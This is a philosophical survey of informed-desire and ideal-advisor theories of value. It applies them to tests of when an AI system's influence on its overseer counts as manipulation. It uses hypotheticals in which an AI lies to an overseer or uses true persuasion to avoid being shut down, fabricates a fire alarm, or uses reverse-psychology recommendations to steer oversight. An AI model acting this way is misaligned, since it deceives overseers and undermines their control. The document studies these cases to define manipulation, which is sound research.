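Sobel and Enoch both make the common assumption that a theory based on actual desires gives too many wrong answers. Heathwood records that Robert Adams considered defective desires "the gravest disadvantage" of such theories and that James Griffin found the objection overwhelming. Murphy opposed this consensus in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999). On his theory, people become well off by getting what they actually desire.

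Murphy rejects two reasons for abandoning actual desires. One is that they often rest on false beliefs, but he thinks the simple theory has a principled way to handle such cases. The bleach case suggests how it might. A actually wants relief from thirst, which bleach will not provide, so we can reach the right answer without imagining an A+ who wants something else.

The other reason is that a false belief may cause a desire that later stops depending on it. Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. For example, a man might take up Welsh because he wrongly believes that his grandfather spoke it, then come to love the language. Learning the truth about his grandfather need not make speaking Welsh any less good for him.

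The philosopher Donald Hubin also relies on actual desires, but counts only those for things people want for their own sake. On his view, someone who is disappointed after getting what they thought they wanted probably never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel admits that this restriction makes relying on actual desires much more plausible, and perhaps as accurate as relying on informed ones. Enoch replies that choosing one class of actual desires needs justification just as much as idealizing does.

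Murphy's view is less attractive when the desire seems to be a mistake. Shope describes a man who wants solitude because he wrongly believes that everybody dislikes him. If the origin of a desire doesn't matter, solitude is good for this man as long as he wants it. Some people will accept that, but Brandt's therapy was supposed to correct this kind of desire.

It is also a serious weakness in an influence test. Suppose a system tells its overseer a false story about the suffering of an earlier system that was shut down. The overseer comes to care about keeping the present system running, and still cares after forgetting the story. On a definition based on the overseer's current desires, leaving the system running is now the right result, partly because of the lie. Designers could avoid this by using the desires the overseer had before the system could influence them. The informed verdict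 would then be evidence of how to satisfy those earlier desires and would not define what the overseer ought to want.

### Carlsmith on choosing a procedure

In contrast to Murphy, Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, started out sympathetic to idealizing. He examines a view that he calls idealizing subjectivism and that had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value:

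Something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure.

The words "and because" make this a definition. Without them, informed people might value X because they had discovered that it was already valuable.

It is hard to choose which procedure to use. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its goals. We could make Clippy more knowledgeable and check that the slot still contained the same goal. But we could also read its values directly from the slot, so idealizing it would add nothing to our account of what it values. People have no such slot. The procedure is supposed to turn their tangle of desires, habits and beliefs into a coherent set of values, so we can't choose the right one by checking that it leaves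 their values unchanged.

Carlsmith thinks people underestimate how strange a fully informed being would be. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce off tiny mirrors and compute something the actual Joe cannot understand. The actual Joe would prefer happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a ridiculously serious mistake, and Carlsmith asks whether there is any fact about which of them is right.

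He raises the same question about a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do this to her too. Full information seems to include the novel, but she might reasonably call it brainwashing before reading it, even though she would consider it a revelation afterward.

One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker could convince people of anything, their agreement with him on any one point means little. But people also grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few of us think this discredits the attachment. The test also misses messages that manipulate people because of their content, such as an argument that exploits one overseer's particular guilt.

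Carlsmith considers choosing a procedure without reference to A's attitudes, by A's actual attitudes, or by A's idealized attitudes, and finds problems with each. Requiring full information for everyone would help people avoid mistakes about means, but idealizers usually want the procedure to resolve conflicts between ends as well. Relying on A's actual attitudes gives A's views about procedures a special authority over A's other values, and it is unclear why they should have it. Relying on A's idealized attitudes requires a way to idealize A before we have chosen one.

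He concludes that people can choose how much authority to give the verdicts of their various hypothetical selves, but that those selves cannot make that choice for them.

This makes an influence test nearly circular if it uses the informed verdict as a definition. Suppose an AI system could write an entirely true history of its own development that would turn almost any reader against ever shutting it down. Showing the overseer this history passes the test if A+ has read it, because it moves the overseer toward the informed verdict, but may fail if A+ has not. Designers therefore have to decide whether the history enlightens or manipulates before they can apply the test meant to determine this.

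They could let the overseer choose the procedure, as Carlsmith's conclusion suggests, but the overseer would have to choose before the system could influence the choice. The problem is milder if the verdict is only evidence, because an AI system could consult several procedures and treat disagreement as a reason for caution. If A+ would keep the system running after reading the history but shut it down without reading it, the system should be much less confident about what its overseer would want.

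### Zhuang's music festival

Railton wants his account to define a person's good by natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and also to show why the person has a reason to pursue it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that it cannot do both. Zhuang thinks the account works for Lonnie only because we already assume that Lonnie wants to be healthy, and the clear fluids are a means to that. Zhuang looks instead at things that are good for a person in themselves, which Railton calls intrinsic goods.

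Zhuang's example is David, another unhappy traveller, who feels like turning on the radio although it has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is good in itself for David, his informed self would presumably want him to go. But music isn't good in itself for everybody, and Zhuang asks how we could tell that it is for David.

If only David's informed self knows, Zhuang argues, then David's good depends on a personal desire that the account leaves unexplained. What is good for David reduces to what David thinks is good for him, which makes the account circular.

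If instead we can tell because David is already a music lover, his good depends on his present state of mind, so it lacks the independence Railton wanted. This explanation also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it if they heard it.

Suppose David would become a music lover if he had full information, but now feels nothing for music. Zhuang doubts that the informed David's enthusiasm gives the actual David any reason to go to a festival he would not enjoy.

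Zhuang doubts the suggestion that all people share the same basic interests. Even if most people benefit from music in itself, this would not show that David does. He also rejects the reply that music is only a means to happiness, because people ordinarily value things other than happiness for their own sake, such as friendship and liberty.

The charge of circularity seems hasty. Wanting something is different from thinking it good, as with smokers who wish they did not want cigarettes. An account that defines David's good by his informed desires is circular only if those desires depend on a judgment about what is good for him. That is more likely with an advisor, who may ask what would be good for David, than with an ideal self, who just picks something to do. Railton tries to avoid the circularity by having A+ ask what he would want if he were in A's place.

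Railton could also accept that David's good depends on his psychology. He always counted facts about a person among those that determine the person's good, and he mainly wanted that good to be independent of the person's opinion of it. For example, a music lover may not realize that a festival would do him good.

The objection about David's lack of feeling for music is the strongest of the three, but its strength depends on how soon he would enjoy the festival. If he would start to enjoy himself after two songs, his informed self could recommend it as a friend might recommend a restaurant. If he would need years of musical education first, a careful advisor would know this and not send him. The ideal self formulation doesn't allow for this, because a music-loving David+ would go. Even a careful advisor needs some way to decide whether David should begin those years of education, and Zhuang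 is right that information about music does not obviously provide it.

Zhuang thinks the current version of Railton's account fails, but leaves open that a later one might explain how natural facts determine what is good for a person in itself. Until someone provides that explanation, a test that defines acceptable influence by the overseer's informed verdict has the same gap whenever the overseer's basic priorities are at issue. If the test instead uses the verdict as evidence, A+'s desires no longer have to create a reason by themselves, but Zhuang's question of how we could know what A+ wants becomes a practical one. An AI system can predict what A+ wants from the overseer's present priorities, which may be mistaken, or from the priorities it expects the overseer to acquire with more information, which the overseer may not accept.

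## 1997 to 2024: whether advice is a separate standard

The objections of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb mostly apply to any informed self, whether it chooses or advises. From 1997 on, other philosophers asked whether choosing and advising are as different as Railton and Smith thought. Some argued that the ideal advisor is the same as the ideal self. Others accepted the difference but thought that defining reasons by advice loses the link between reasons and motivation that Smith wanted to keep.

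### Johnson's dilemma

The ideal self formulation, which Smith called the example model, links reasons to motivation: if A has a reason to do something, A would be moved to do it if A were rational. Johnson argues that Smith's advice model loses this link. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Johnson says that A+, the fully rational version of A, has an "advising" desire, which is a desire that A do something rather than a desire to do it. A+ wants the furious squash player to leave the court, but A+ is not the one who has to leave, and the player may not want to. On the advice model, then, A can have a reason to do something that neither A nor A+ wants to do.

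Smith could restore the link by tying A's reasons to what would motivate A, but Johnson argues that Smith's model would then collapse into the example model. Johnson also thinks the example model can handle Smith's cases, and that Smith has only proposed an unambitious conception of practical rationality. A defender of the example model might say, for instance, that a rational person with a violent temper would know about it and keep away from the opponent. Being rational would then include managing one's faults, which is less ambitious than having none.

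That may work for a bad temper, but it is harder to see how it could work for faulty reasoning. Tubert, drawing on a remark by Williams, points out that if A's circumstances include the fact that A is reasoning badly, nobody who reasons well can be in those circumstances. For example, a man might panic and miscalculate whenever he has to do sums in a hurry. We can't ask what he would do if he were reasoning perfectly while miscalculating. But we can ask what he, reasoning perfectly, would want his panicking self to do, and the answer might be to hand the sums to somebody else.

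Ignorance works the same way, because a fully informed person can't be in the position of someone who doesn't know when the film starts. The two formulations therefore stay separate whenever A's situation includes a fault that the idealization removes.

### Advice from someone else

Wiland (2000), in *Good advice and rational action*, thinks that taking advice seriously leads away from internalism, not back to the example model. People only take advice from other people. A patient can ask a doctor what to do and then question the answer, but nobody has access to what their own fully rational self would say. Wiland concludes that a model of reasons based on advice has to reflect this. Whether such a model supports internalism depends on what a good adviser would say, and we can't know that unless we are fully rational.

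A defender can reply that a definition doesn't have to be something people can consult. Railton thought clear fluids were good for Lonnie even if nobody knew it. The objection has more force against an influence test, because somebody has to apply it. An overseer gets the AI system's estimate of A+'s advice, which is advice from someone else. Railton trusted A+ because A+ identifies so closely with A, but an AI system that estimates what A+ would say may not care about A at all.

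In later papers that Tubert discusses, Wiland adds that what advisors recommend can differ from what they want. For example, a therapist tells a couple to abstain from sex because she expects the ban to make them have more of it. If the couple's reasons depended on what an advisor would say to them, they would have a reason to abstain, even though the therapist wants the opposite.

Tubert replies that the therapist is treating the couple, and in some sense manipulating them, rather than advising them. For Tubert, advice is sincere and addresses a person's rational side, even when it allows for the person's lapses. An influence test could use the same restriction. If an overseer habitually does the opposite of what a system recommends, the system could recommend continuing a transfer to get the overseer to halt it. The overseer would then make the decision that A+ would want, but the system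 wouldn't have given advice.

### Reasons that information destroys

Sobel agrees that advice can break the link between reasons and motivation, but he thinks this is a reason to reject the link. He is arguing against Williams, who held that a consideration gives someone a reason only if that person could act because of it. Williams's example was Owen Wingrave, who comes from a long line of soldiers but has no motive that joining the army would serve. If family honour means nothing to Owen, it can't explain anything he does, so on Williams's view it gives him no reason to enlist.

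Sobel argues that some good reasons fail this condition. A reason is fragile if A has it but A+ lacks it because becoming informed destroys it. A's reason to look up a film time is an example. Sobel suspects such reasons are common, since turning a person into an ideal advisor takes extreme changes.

A reason is superfragile if it is gone by the time anyone is in a position to appreciate it. Sobel's example is a food with a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. A+ knows the taste and recommends the food to A, who has never had it. But A+ has no desire to eat the food, and A can't be moved by a taste A doesn't know. According to Sobel, the taste could therefore never move anyone, informed or not, to try the food.

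He still thinks A's reasons depend on what A cares about, and trying the food would serve something A cares about. He only denies that there must be some version of A who would be moved to act on each of A's reasons.

Robertson replies that neither kind of reason refutes Williams. A man who is ignorant of something may have a reason to go to the library, and A+ lacks this reason because A+ isn't ignorant of it. But Williams only requires that the man could go to the library because he is ignorant, and he could do so if he noticed that there is something he doesn't know.

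She also thinks Sobel has misidentified the reason in the food example. In her view, A's reason is that the food has an unusual taste and A has never tried it. A can learn this fact without tasting anything, and it might well move A to order the dish.

Even a true superfragile reason would not refute Williams, because of the logic of the two claims. Let P be "this consideration gives A a reason to act" and Q be "A deliberates soundly and acts because of this consideration". With ◇ for "it is possible that", the claims are:

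- **Williams:** P → ◇Q
- **Sobel, for a superfragile reason:** ¬◇(P ∧ Q)

Sobel claims that P and Q can't both be true in the same situation. Williams claims that if P is true, there is some possible situation in which Q is true, and P may be false in that situation. Robertson compares this to the view that a carpenter could have built the very same table with one different nail. She couldn't have built it with only the first nail and also with only the second, but that doesn't rule out her using the second instead.

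According to Tubert, Sobel answered in 2003 that superfragile reasons arise where people need first-hand experience to appreciate a consideration. Raising a child may be such a case. Robertson sympathises with the thought that people can see the value of raising a child only by doing it, but thinks it isn't strictly true. Tubert is also sceptical, because someone we trust could convince us that an experience is worth having even if we can't know exactly what it is like.

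Robertson's logical point seems right, but it defends Williams's view and not the ideal self formulation. That formulation still implies that there is no reason to go to the library, because it requires A+ to have full information. Williams's idealized agent needs only the information relevant to the action in question. Robertson wonders whether an advisor needs more than that, since an advisor could recognize A's ignorance while sharing it.

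An ideal self with so little information would look up the film time, which gives some support to Johnson's claim that the example model can cope. But it would be much less useful to an overseer. If A+ knows only that the overseer hasn't read the logs, A+ can tell the overseer to read them, but can't say whether to halt the system if there is no time to read them.

Robertson then offers her own counterexample to Williams. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can already deliberate soundly, even on a single matter. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take the pill, but any version of her who could think soundly about whether to take it would refuse, and would be right to. Robertson isn't certain that the counterexample works. If it does, idealizing someone even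 modestly can remove a reason they have, and only an advisor can say what Emma should do, because the advisor can recommend the pill without taking it.

### How the fallacy can return

An ideal-advisor account can still commit the conditional fallacy if its question is badly worded. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Richard Chappell's *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a case in which this wording goes wrong. A's strongest desire is never to decline mentally, and A would rather die than do so. Becoming informed need not remove this desire, so A+ may have it too. But A+ is far more intelligent than A, so being in A's condition would be a steep decline for A+. A+ would therefore want to die if put in A's place, and Railton's test implies that death is good for A, even though A hasn't declined at all.

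This problem arises because a desire that compares a person's present with their own past changes meaning when a different person has it. Unlike Sobel's worry that A+ might think A better off dead, it doesn't require A+ to think badly of A's life.

Chappell describes two repairs. The first, which he credits to Liz Harman, fixes what A's desire refers to before the idealization begins, so that A+ wants to be no less intelligent than A actually is and would have no complaint about being in A's position. The second asks A+ to suppose that he is A and always has been, and to say what he wants on that supposition. A+ can still use what he knows, as long as he doesn't suppose that A knows it. For example, he might reason that a subject is fascinating, so supposing he had never heard of it, he ought to take a course. A commenter on the post objected that it wasn't clear exactly when A+ should use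 his extra knowledge or set it aside.

Smith's wording seems to avoid the problem because it concerns what A+ wants A to do in A's own world, where A+ can see that A hasn't declined. If so, the problem comes from one way of asking for advice rather than from advice itself.

Chappell also asks why Railton needs A+. If A+ keeps all of A's ultimate desires, we could define A's good directly as whatever would best fulfil them. Railton told Chappell that new information might change those desires, an answer Chappell finds puzzling. If learning every fact about snails happened to make people want to count blades of grass, he thinks this would reveal a fault in human psychology and wouldn't make counting grass good for anyone. A commenter suggested that A+ would know where the strange desire came from and might have other desires that opposed it.

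The philosopher Kate Manne gave the advisor's role to another person, which fits Wiland's point that people take advice only from others. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun, 2015) describes her view that a person, A, has a reason to do something only if A would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal conversation about what to do. The other party is a human being who has all the relevant information, is as rational as a human can be, and is wise and well disposed toward A.

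Hyun's counterexample is Mrs Prideful, who would become so depressed if she met anyone far more rational than she is that she would lose all her ordinary concerns. No actual person is that much more rational, so she lives a normal life. When she is very hungry, she surely has a reason to eat. But a conversation with Manne's advisor would leave her too depressed to want food, so Manne's account implies that she has no reason to eat.

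Manne has an answer for simpler cases. Suppose a man is holding a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. He has a reason to find out what is in it, but a full conversation with the advisor would tell him, leaving him nothing to find out. Manne suggests also considering shorter conversations, such as one in which the advisor says only that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks. He would then want to investigate. Hyun finds this plausible, but it doesn't work for Mrs Prideful, since even the shortest exchange would depress her.

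Mrs Prideful is less of a problem for Railton or Smith, because her A+ can want her to eat without ever meeting or speaking to her. The fallacy returns in Manne's account because a conversation can change the person having it. The same problem would arise if designers asked what an overseer would decide after talking to a perfectly informed expert. Some overseers defer to anyone who seems to know more than they do, so their answers would depend on that deference as well as on the facts.

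### What the advisor holds fixed

An advisor has to take some of A's faults as given and correct others. Tubert builds a rule for this into her definition of a reason:

A has a reason to do X in circumstances C if and only if A+, the version of A who deliberates soundly, would advise A to do X in C. C includes A's abilities and unmotivated desires.

A motivated desire comes from another desire through reasoning. In Tubert's example, someone wants to take the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. If it doesn't, they should stop wanting to take it. The desire to go to the beach might be unmotivated, if they just woke up with it. Tubert's advisor holds that desire fixed, because it doesn't depend on another desire that could show it to be a mistake. A motivated desire counts only if sound reasoning still connects it to an unmotivated one. It can fail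 this test if the original desire fades, or if the reasoning contains a false belief or a bad inference.

The rule treats Williams's example of a man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin in the same way as the bleach. If the man's desire for a gin and tonic doesn't rest on another desire, the advisor keeps it and drops the desire to drink from the glass. The man therefore has no reason to drink from the glass, but he may have a reason to buy some gin. If the advisor held all the man's desires fixed, he would have to count the wish to drink from the glass in favour of drinking petrol, and if he held none of them fixed, he couldn't say why the man should buy gin rather than beer.

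So far the ideal self would do equally well, since A+ wouldn't drink petrol either, but only an advisor would tell the man to check what is in the glass. To give this advice, the advisor must count the man's mistake as part of his circumstances, although Tubert's definition mentions only abilities and desires. The advisor therefore has to take the false belief into account without relying on it. The man's belief that he is holding gin gives him a reason to check the glass, but not to drink from it.

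The rule has more trouble with unmotivated desires that depend on false beliefs. Tubert's example is someone who wants a round square for its own sake because they think such a thing could exist. The advisor holds this desire fixed but is unlikely to recommend acting on it, since nothing could satisfy it. Shope's man's wish for solitude also rests on a false belief, but solitude is possible, so Tubert's advisor would apparently have to respect his desire. The rule corrects mistakes about how to get what one wants, but not most mistakes about what to want.

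Tubert thinks her rule also answers Johnson and Sobel. Because the advice starts from desires A already has, A always has some motive that could lead to the recommended act. Someone may not want to take the number 5 bus, but their desire to get to the beach could move them to take it. She concludes that an advisor can give only internal reasons. Philip Pettit and Smith had allowed for external ones, which A+ would want A to act on although A can't recognize or respond to them. Tubert replies that an advisor who takes A's abilities into account would never recommend acting on such reasons, just as we wouldn't advise a friend who is late for work to fly there.

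But someone may be able to do something without being able to appreciate why they should. Emma can swallow the pill, and a sound advisor would want her to, so Tubert's definition seems to give her a reason. Tubert also says that a consideration can't be a reason for someone who can't recognize and respond to it. Emma arguably can't respond to the fact that the pill would cure her, because that would mean deliberating soundly. If so, Tubert has to give up either the definition or the requirement. The definition alone would work better for an influence test, since an overseer who can't follow a technical argument can still press a button, and A+ may well want them to press it.

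Tubert's advisor may also be more like A than the one Rosati objected to, because it only has to deliberate soundly about the matter in question. It doesn't have to be fully rational or know what every possible life is like.

### Smith's second thoughts

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, withdrew a large part of the argument he made in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He had argued that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, and he now thinks that argument was circular. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their beliefs and desires as coherent as they can and find satisfying answers to the other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon believes that morality depends on principles people could agree on. To show that one of them had started from bad premises, we would need to know what is desirable, but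 Smith's only evidence for that was the agreement of ideal reasoners. In 1994 he had blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now says he couldn't identify either without assuming what is desirable.

Smith also no longer requires all reasons to be free of arbitrariness. He now thinks people can decide how to live based on whatever desires they happen to have, as long as they meet their moral obligations.

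Smith replaces the old argument with one about what makes an agent a good example of its kind. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if things had gone differently. People are less reliable in this way if they undermine their own later plans or one another's. He therefore argues that every ideal agent wants all agents to be able to learn and get what they want, and wants not to interfere with them as they do so. Ideal agents can differ in their other desires.

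This is a smaller claim than the one Smith gave up, but it is still open to doubt. He admits that the content and weight of the two desires are vague, and he postpones the argument that this is the best account of an ideal agent. A critic could also ask why a theory of reasons is more likely to be true if the agents who follow it succeed more reliably.

The advice model survives these changes. Smith now defends it with the example of a man who cares only about pleasure and pain, and has to choose between a chocolate and an apple. The apple would give him more pleasure in the long run, so his ideal self eats it. But the man himself is tempted by the chocolate, and can resist it only by a painful effort of self-control. Suppose the apple would give him 10 units of pleasure and the chocolate 6. If the effort reduces his pleasure by 2, the apple is still better, by 8 to 6, and his advisor wants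 him to eat it. If the effort reduces it by 5, the apple is worth only 5, and his advisor wants him to have the chocolate. Under the example model he should eat the apple in both cases, because his ideal self never has to make the effort. This argument depends only on a difference between A and A+, so it works whether or not everyone's A+ has the same desires.

The changes affect an influence test that uses Smith's advisor. Overseers can now keep priorities that have nothing to do with morality, but every advisor wants to avoid interfering with people's attempts to learn, even if the overseer doesn't care about that. In the hospital case, such an advisor would object to the invented fire alarm because the lie interferes with the overseer's knowledge of the situation. It might still accept the lie if enough depended on the records, since an ideal agent has to weigh this desire against its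 others.

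## 2004 to 2026: informed verdicts in proposals for AI

Philosophers used the informed verdict to explain what makes something good for a person. AI researchers adopted it to specify what people want in a form that a program could work out, knowing that people often ask for the wrong thing. Their proposals differ in whose verdict the AI should follow, how much better informed that person becomes, and whether the person is choosing or giving advice.

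### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligent AI should aim for if its designers could make it aim for anything. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

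The informed Fred is choosing for himself, so this is the ideal self formulation. An ideal advisor would give the same answer here, as in the bleach case. The two would give different answers, as in the film case, if Fred could look inside the boxes before deciding.

Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his own mistake so that he learns to be more careful. Opening the boxes leaves the decision to Fred, while destroying box A takes it away from him. Moving the diamond makes his request the right one, and he never finds out that he guessed wrong. An AI that knows an informed Fred would choose box B knows what Fred wants, but not which of these things it may do to him.

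Coherent extrapolated volition extends the idea to everyone. Yudkowsky defines it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The condition of knowing more applies to Fred's choice between the boxes, while thinking faster applies to solutions he would find and prefer if he had another week to think.

Fred's ultimate wants can change if he becomes more the person he wishes to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Railton's corrections to facts and reasoning might not remove the hatred, since Fred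 could hate Steve without being wrong about him. Yudkowsky relies on Fred's desire to have different desires, much as Lewis did. The last condition, growing up together, has the AI predict how people would influence one another, because a person who made every decision alone would turn out differently.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a volition to the actual person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people who help their friends should keep to short distances, because people predict each other badly and like to meddle. If Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, a friend should accept his decision. This rule is stricter than Rosati's second tier, which requires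 only that Fred, thinking clearly, would care what his informed self wants.

Yudkowsky allows an AI to go farther, but he trusts distant selves more when they warn against something than when they recommend it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions become too chaotic, he thinks the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

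An influence test could borrow this asymmetry by giving a predicted "halt" more weight than a predicted "continue". That works well in the hospital case, since the day staff can restart the transfer, but less well in cases where stopping could do irreversible damage. Within days, Yudkowsky stopped assuming that the scheme's rules about how much agreement an AI needs before acting belonged in its first program.

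### Running a decision again with better beliefs

In a comment on the post by crazy88 and Muehlhauser, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky explains the basic method with an analogy to chess. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless unless the program can work out what a good move is. Once the programmer defines winning in a way that a computer can check, the program can search possible moves and approximate the best one, even if it could never finish the search. The commenter wanted a similarly usable definition of helping someone.

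The method has four steps:

1. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts the person's decisions.
2. It separates what the person ultimately values from what the person believes.
3. It replaces the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones.
4. It runs the model again.

In the bleach case, an accurate model from the first step predicts that the person will drink from the glass. After the replacement, the model contains the fact that the glass holds bleach and still includes the person's desire for water, so it predicts that the person would leave the glass alone and drink water.

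Taken literally, this produces a choice, because the model shows what the person would do with the AI's beliefs, so it has the usual problem with film times. The problem hardly matters if the AI runs errands for people, since it can tell them when the film starts. It matters when people have to act on their own knowledge, as an overseer does. The AI would then have to use the improved model to predict what the person, with the AI's beliefs, would want their actual self to do, given what their actual self believes.

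The second step may be the hardest. The commenter expects an accurate model of human decisions to be messy and to lack the consistent goals that the method needs. He doubts that either "idealization" or "extrapolation", as the post defines them, would be enough to produce coherent advice. Crazy88 and Muehlhauser define an idealized agent as one with certain perfect features, such as unlimited knowledge, however it got them. An extrapolated agent is the result of particular changes or experiences and may be far from perfect. The hospital overseer would be extrapolated after a week of reading the logs, while A+ is idealized.

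In an earlier paper, Muehlhauser and a co-author argued that human values are too complex to specify easily, and recommended theories of value based on ideal preferences as a promising basis for machine ethics. His later post with crazy88 uses the informed verdict to estimate what people value, not to define it. They proposed that a first AI would use this estimate to work out what kind of superintelligence to build.

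Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, uses the same idea to define what is right as the result of extrapolating the speaker's mind as it is at the moment of speaking. It names the ideal advisor theories of Railton and the economist John Harsanyi among its closest antecedents. The definition makes the standard hard to tamper with. If a pill would make you want to kill people, taking it would not make killing right, because the standard depends on your mind before the pill. Similarly, an AI system that gave its overseer new values would not change what was right by the overseer's original standard.

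The definition also lets the extrapolated person consider more arguments, provided that these aren't "hacking my brain". The page's example is a pattern of rotating spirals that changes people's minds without giving them any reason. But to exclude such things before working out the verdict, an AI must already know what counts as manipulation. Arbital would use the conditions that people themselves would endorse to tell a valid argument from one that merely changes minds. That excludes the spirals, which almost nobody would defend. It is less clear how to treat Carlsmith's novel, which people call brainwashing before they read it and a revelation afterward.

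### Wishes addressed to the AI

A companion page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the plan for everyone more simply. A superintelligence would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only where most people's wishes, extrapolated in this way, agreed. It would stop a runaway machine from turning people into paperclips, for instance, but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

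The informed people have wishes about a world in which the actual people are still uninformed, so their wishes resemble advice. But Railton and Smith ask what A+ would want A to want or do, whereas this plan relies on what A+ would want the AI to do. In the hospital case, A+ would probably want the agent to halt the transfer even if A ordered it to continue. An agent following the plan would therefore disobey its overseer on the grounds that the overseer, if informed, would want it to.

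Arbital intends the plan for an autonomous superintelligence whose designers are extremely confident that they can give it a very complicated goal. It does not recommend the plan for systems that are still under supervision, and it says that a first AI should probably be one that carries out limited tasks.

Combining many people's wishes creates another problem, even if each person is perfectly informed. If the AI lets representatives bargain, the result depends on what happens when they fail to agree. A note added to the page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how badly this can go if the AI would then choose one person at random to decide everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make life hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For everyone else, the random choice is worth

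0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. The 1% could then demand control of nearly everything in return for not carrying out their wishes. Full information doesn't help, because by assumption they still want this when informed. The members of an oversight board are unlikely to be so extreme, but their informed verdict would also depend on the rule that applies when they disagree.

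### Harm and covertness

Coherent extrapolated volition mainly concerns what an AI should achieve. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how AI systems affect people while pursuing their goals, including when the designers did not intend to manipulate anyone. For example, a video recommender trained to maximize viewing might learn to draw people into a long series because they hate to abandon one they have already watched for hours.

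They found that definitions of manipulation vary along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if changing people earns the system a better score in training. The system has intent, roughly, if it behaves as if it were planning to change them. Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if it leaves them worse off.

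Covertness helps to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since people can't consent to influence they don't notice and may fail to resist it. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes, and even the designers of a complex system may not understand what it is doing.

Carroll and colleagues consider a definition on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. Measuring harm this way requires a baseline, and the person's state before the interaction is a poor one, because people change anyway and a good news service ought to change what its readers believe. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system.

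The definition also needs a standard for being better off, which a full-information account could provide. But such an account has no direct test for covertness, so it permits the invented fire alarm in the hospital case.

Carroll and colleagues mention a milder case. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, partly because people don't bother to opt out. Someone can think this is beneficial and still object that it bypasses people's deliberation. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition, and they think the lack of one, along with the lack of reliable measurements, is a reason for precaution.

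### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) comes closest to an influence test based on an informed verdict. Tarsney defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move what someone does further from what they would endorse doing under "semi-ideal" conditions. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move someone's beliefs about that question further from what they would endorse believing under those conditions.

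A person is in semi-ideal conditions if they are presented with all the available information relevant to the matter and have enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. This is a much weaker idealization than Railton's. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that people draw the right conclusions from this information, reason well, or have unlimited time.

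He keeps the idealization weak so that researchers could put people in such conditions, or close to them, and see what they think. Nobody can observe what a perfectly informed and rational person would want, so he thinks a standard based on that would invite paternalism. The weaker standard also avoids many of the problems Sobel and Rosati raised, because someone who has spent a week reading about a decision hasn't lived many different lives and is still recognizably the same person.

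Tarsney uses "endorse" in the ideal advisor sense: the person endorses a choice as appropriate "in her actual circumstances, from the vantage point of her semi-ideal circumstances". In a footnote he says that an earlier version of the paper used the ideal self formulation, which he dropped because a person may need to gather information that their informed counterpart already has. Discussion at a workshop, particularly with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, helped him see the problem.

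Suppose the hospital overseer would halt the transfer if the agent stayed silent. The agent truthfully says that every error can be repaired, and the overseer lets the transfer continue. The statement is manipulative if it tends to have this effect and the overseer, after reading everything relevant, would regard continuing as the worse option for someone who doesn't know the database. This holds even though the statement is true, and even if the agent meant well. Tarsney leaves the system's intentions out of the definition because researchers disagree about whether AI systems have any, and because a system that persuades its operators to do something dangerous is a threat either way.

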